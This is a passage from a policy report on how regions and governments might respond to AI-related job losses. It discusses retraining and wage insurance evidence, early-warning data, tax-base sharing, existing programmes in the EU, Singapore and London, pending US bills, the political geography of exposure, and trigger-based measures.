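Most people who used TAA chose or had to accept training, and American think tanks disagree about whether the programme worked. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones that found it ineffective at improving participants' employment. The Century Foundation replies that the 2012 evaluation measured results too soon. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning $3,000 a year less than similar workers, but some had spent up to two of those years in full-time training.

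A later study compared workers whom the government approved for TAA with those it rejected. According to The Century Foundation, those who received training earned $50,000 more over ten years. The study appears to be earlier work by Hyman, who found that approved and rejected applications were often similar and that approval depended partly on the investigator. This makes the comparison fairer than most. From 2009 to 2022, TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each including extended benefits, so a gain of $50,000 would justify the cost.

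Training and wage insurance may be about equally useful in the long run, since *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found similar long-run results for the two in Virginia. Wage insurance probably suits older workers better, because they have fewer years in which to use a new qualification. A 25-year-old has more time to use one and less to gain from insurance based on past pay. Graduates who never got a first job would receive nothing from wage insurance.

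Training also depends on someone correctly predicting which jobs will grow. A laid-off factory worker in 2010 could train as a bookkeeper, but that would be a risky choice now. Nursing and electrical work are less exposed to language models, but training for them can take years, and displaced office workers may not want these jobs. Workers also need enough savings or public support to live on while they study.

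If a programme covered only AI layoffs, its administrators would struggle to decide who qualifies. Investigators for the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and approved about 61% of applications. If a bank cuts 100 jobs after a bad year in which it also introduced AI, neither the bank nor the government may know how many of the cuts were due to AI. Helping displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss would be simpler and fairer.

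### Early warning data

Regions would learn more about AI's early effects on employment from payroll records of new hires, broken down by age and occupation, than from layoff notices. The clearest change so far is that firms hire fewer young people into exposed jobs, which layoff notices don't record.

Surveys can also show what employers plan to do. Farrant reports in *Nearly half of London jobs at risk of AI disruption* that in March 2026, about 5% of British businesses that use AI said it had already led them to cut total staff, and 17% expected it to do so during the year. These are shares of firms rather than jobs, so they don't show how many people lost work. National figures also can't show whether the losses are in London or Leeds.

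Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to state on official layoff notices whether automation was a reason. Employers have little to gain from answering yes, so a low number of yes answers would be weak evidence that AI isn't causing layoffs.

### Adoption, diversification and shared taxes

Helping firms adopt AI is popular with governments, but there is little good evidence on how much this help raises productivity or how it affects jobs. Evidence on earlier digital technology gives reason for caution, as Barreto and colleagues find that losses of routine manual jobs were concentrated in the small and medium-sized firms that adoption grants usually target. Large firms may find it easier to move people into new roles. Governments could require firms that receive grants to plan for staff whose tasks will change, although this would be hard to enforce.

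Barreto and colleagues also recommend attracting a wider range of industries. Since AI affects the same office occupations in most industries, a knowledge region would gain more from a new hospital or laboratory, where much of the work is physical, than from another kind of office employer.

Diversification can also make less exposed regions more exposed to AI. South Korea has moved public institutions out of the Seoul area to support other cities. Such moves bring stable jobs to regions with few offices, but many of those jobs are administrative and therefore more exposed to AI.

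Sharing tax revenue among municipalities addresses the damage to public services. In Minnesota's Twin Cities region, each municipality contributes 40% of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax base since 1971 to a common pool. The region distributes the pool among municipalities, giving more to those with weaker tax bases. Suppose an office suburb's tax base has grown by $500 million, so it contributes $200 million. If its offices then lose $100 million in value, its contribution falls to $160 million. The suburb bears $60 million of the loss and the pool bears the other $40 million.

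Pooling property taxes across a region protects a suburb that depends on one office park. It protects the region much less if offices lose value everywhere at once, because the pool shrinks. Only a state or national government could then spread the loss more widely.

### Measures in force by late 2026

Most existing measures are for job losses in general, not AI in particular. The EU's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers helps pay for training and job searches after large layoffs, usually of at least 200 workers, and since 2021 its rules have covered automation. The fund could help if a Dublin technology firm dismissed 500 people at once, but not if 50 firms each stopped hiring ten graduates a year.

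Singapore subsidizes training for older workers and supports people who lose their jobs. In 2024 it gave citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 each to spend on courses, with an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month for those who study full time. Since 2025 it has also paid up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily and look for new ones. These payments exclude foreigners on work passes and people who earned more than S$5,000 a month, including many of the managers and finance professionals who account for much of Singapore's exposure to AI.

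London has gone further than most cities in planning specifically for AI. In July, the mayor accepted his taskforce's recommendations and backed £30 million in funding. That is about £13 for each of the 2.4 million Londoners in exposed occupations, or about £50 for each of the 600,000 who would find it harder to adapt. It could pay for advice and pilot projects, but not for large-scale retraining.

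### Proposals in the United States

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs in the US Congress in the year to mid-March 2026. Members have since introduced several larger ones. The table shows three of these, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Introduced | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar's bill | August 2026 | A tax on AI use would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment |
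| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | AI companies would pay into a fund for workers and communities |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Unemployment benefits would cover more people and last longer in a downturn |

Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). AI can do relatively little of this work, and a national tax would bring exposed regions outside money to pay for it, as Medicare may have done for former factory regions.

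Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create an "AI Horizon Fund", financed by the AI industry. According to statements of support in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, the fund would pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. For graduates who can't get a first job, paid work with a credential might be a better fit than another course.

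Senator Ron Wyden's bill would raise the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from the usual 26 weeks to 52 once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). It would also set national minimum standards for a system that now varies greatly between states.

Other proposals would improve the data on AI's effect on jobs. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would change how closely the government tracks this effect and how employers handle layoffs, according to Fisher Phillips's *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a similar effort by a bipartisan pair of senators.

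### How exposed places vote

The politics of these proposals depends partly on where exposed workers live. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) scored American counties' exposure using their mix of occupations and data on how people use Claude. They gave uses in which Claude does the task itself twice the weight of uses in which it helps a person. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 had 75% of the 100 counties' total population.

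AI exposure probably doesn't explain why exposed counties vote Democratic. They have many office workers and graduates, who tend to vote that way for other reasons. The researchers say that if AI anxiety grows, much of it may be in places like Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle, but they don't claim that exposed counties face imminent job losses.

A fund for exposed places would be hard to pass because most of the money would go to rich, Democratic areas, while every state has two senators, including Republican states with little exposure such as Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. But state exposure scores range only from about 10% to 17%, so even the least exposed states have many exposed workers. Support for displaced workers wherever they live would therefore be easier to defend in Congress, and a deal could include help with AI adoption for less exposed states.

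The sponsors of recent bills fit this pattern. Democrats sponsored the Casar, Kelly and Wyden bills, which would all spend substantial amounts. Both parties have backed proposals for better data, which cost much less. Arizona and Georgia may matter most because they are swing states and among the 15 most exposed states.

Voters of both parties want more action on AI. In a survey cited in *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026), 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents said the government should do more to regulate it. Support for regulation does not necessarily mean support for paying for retraining, however, and neither party has won much trust. In another poll, 20% of Americans thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats.

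### Choosing before the effects are clear

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about whether AI will displace workers is no excuse for delay. But some measures would be wasteful or harmful if the job losses never came, so it makes sense for regions to prepare those measures now and start them only if specified conditions arise.

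| Measure | If many people lose work | If few do | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better local hiring data | Shows which jobs are shrinking | Helps colleges plan courses | Now |
| More housing and child care | Helps people change jobs or move | Helps residents anyway | Now |
| Wage insurance | Gets people back to work sooner | Costs little, as few people claim | Now |
| Tax sharing | Spreads the losses | Spreads the gains | Now |
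| Much longer unemployment benefits | Support local spending | May lengthen some job searches | At a trigger |
| Large public job programmes | Replace some lost jobs | Take workers from other employers | At a trigger |

Cities can collect data and allow more housing on their own, but wage insurance and longer benefits usually have to come from a state or national government. Cities may help most by having training places and job advice ready when that money arrives.

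*Resilient by Design* proposes a similar division for income support. If AI causes only a temporary rise in unemployment, displaced workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the emphasis would shift to a guaranteed income. Encouraging people to search harder makes much less sense when there are no jobs to find.

A trigger based on state unemployment could miss a regional slump. Suppose Wyden's 8.5% threshold applied to each state's unemployment rate, and 100,000 people in the San Jose area lost their jobs. Local unemployment would rise from 3.7% to about 13%, but California's would rise only from 5.5% to about 6%, so San Jose would not qualify for the extra help. A trigger based on local labour markets would avoid this.

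Unemployment is also a late signal if firms mainly stop hiring. A region could therefore begin paying employers to take on trainees when two conditions are met, such as a 10% fall over two years in the number of people under 30 in exposed jobs, and a fall in the share of all young residents in work. The second condition would rule out cases where young people had simply found better work elsewhere in the region. The payments could begin without proof that AI was the cause. The region would also need a rule for stopping them, since employers who get used to a subsidy will lobby to keep it.
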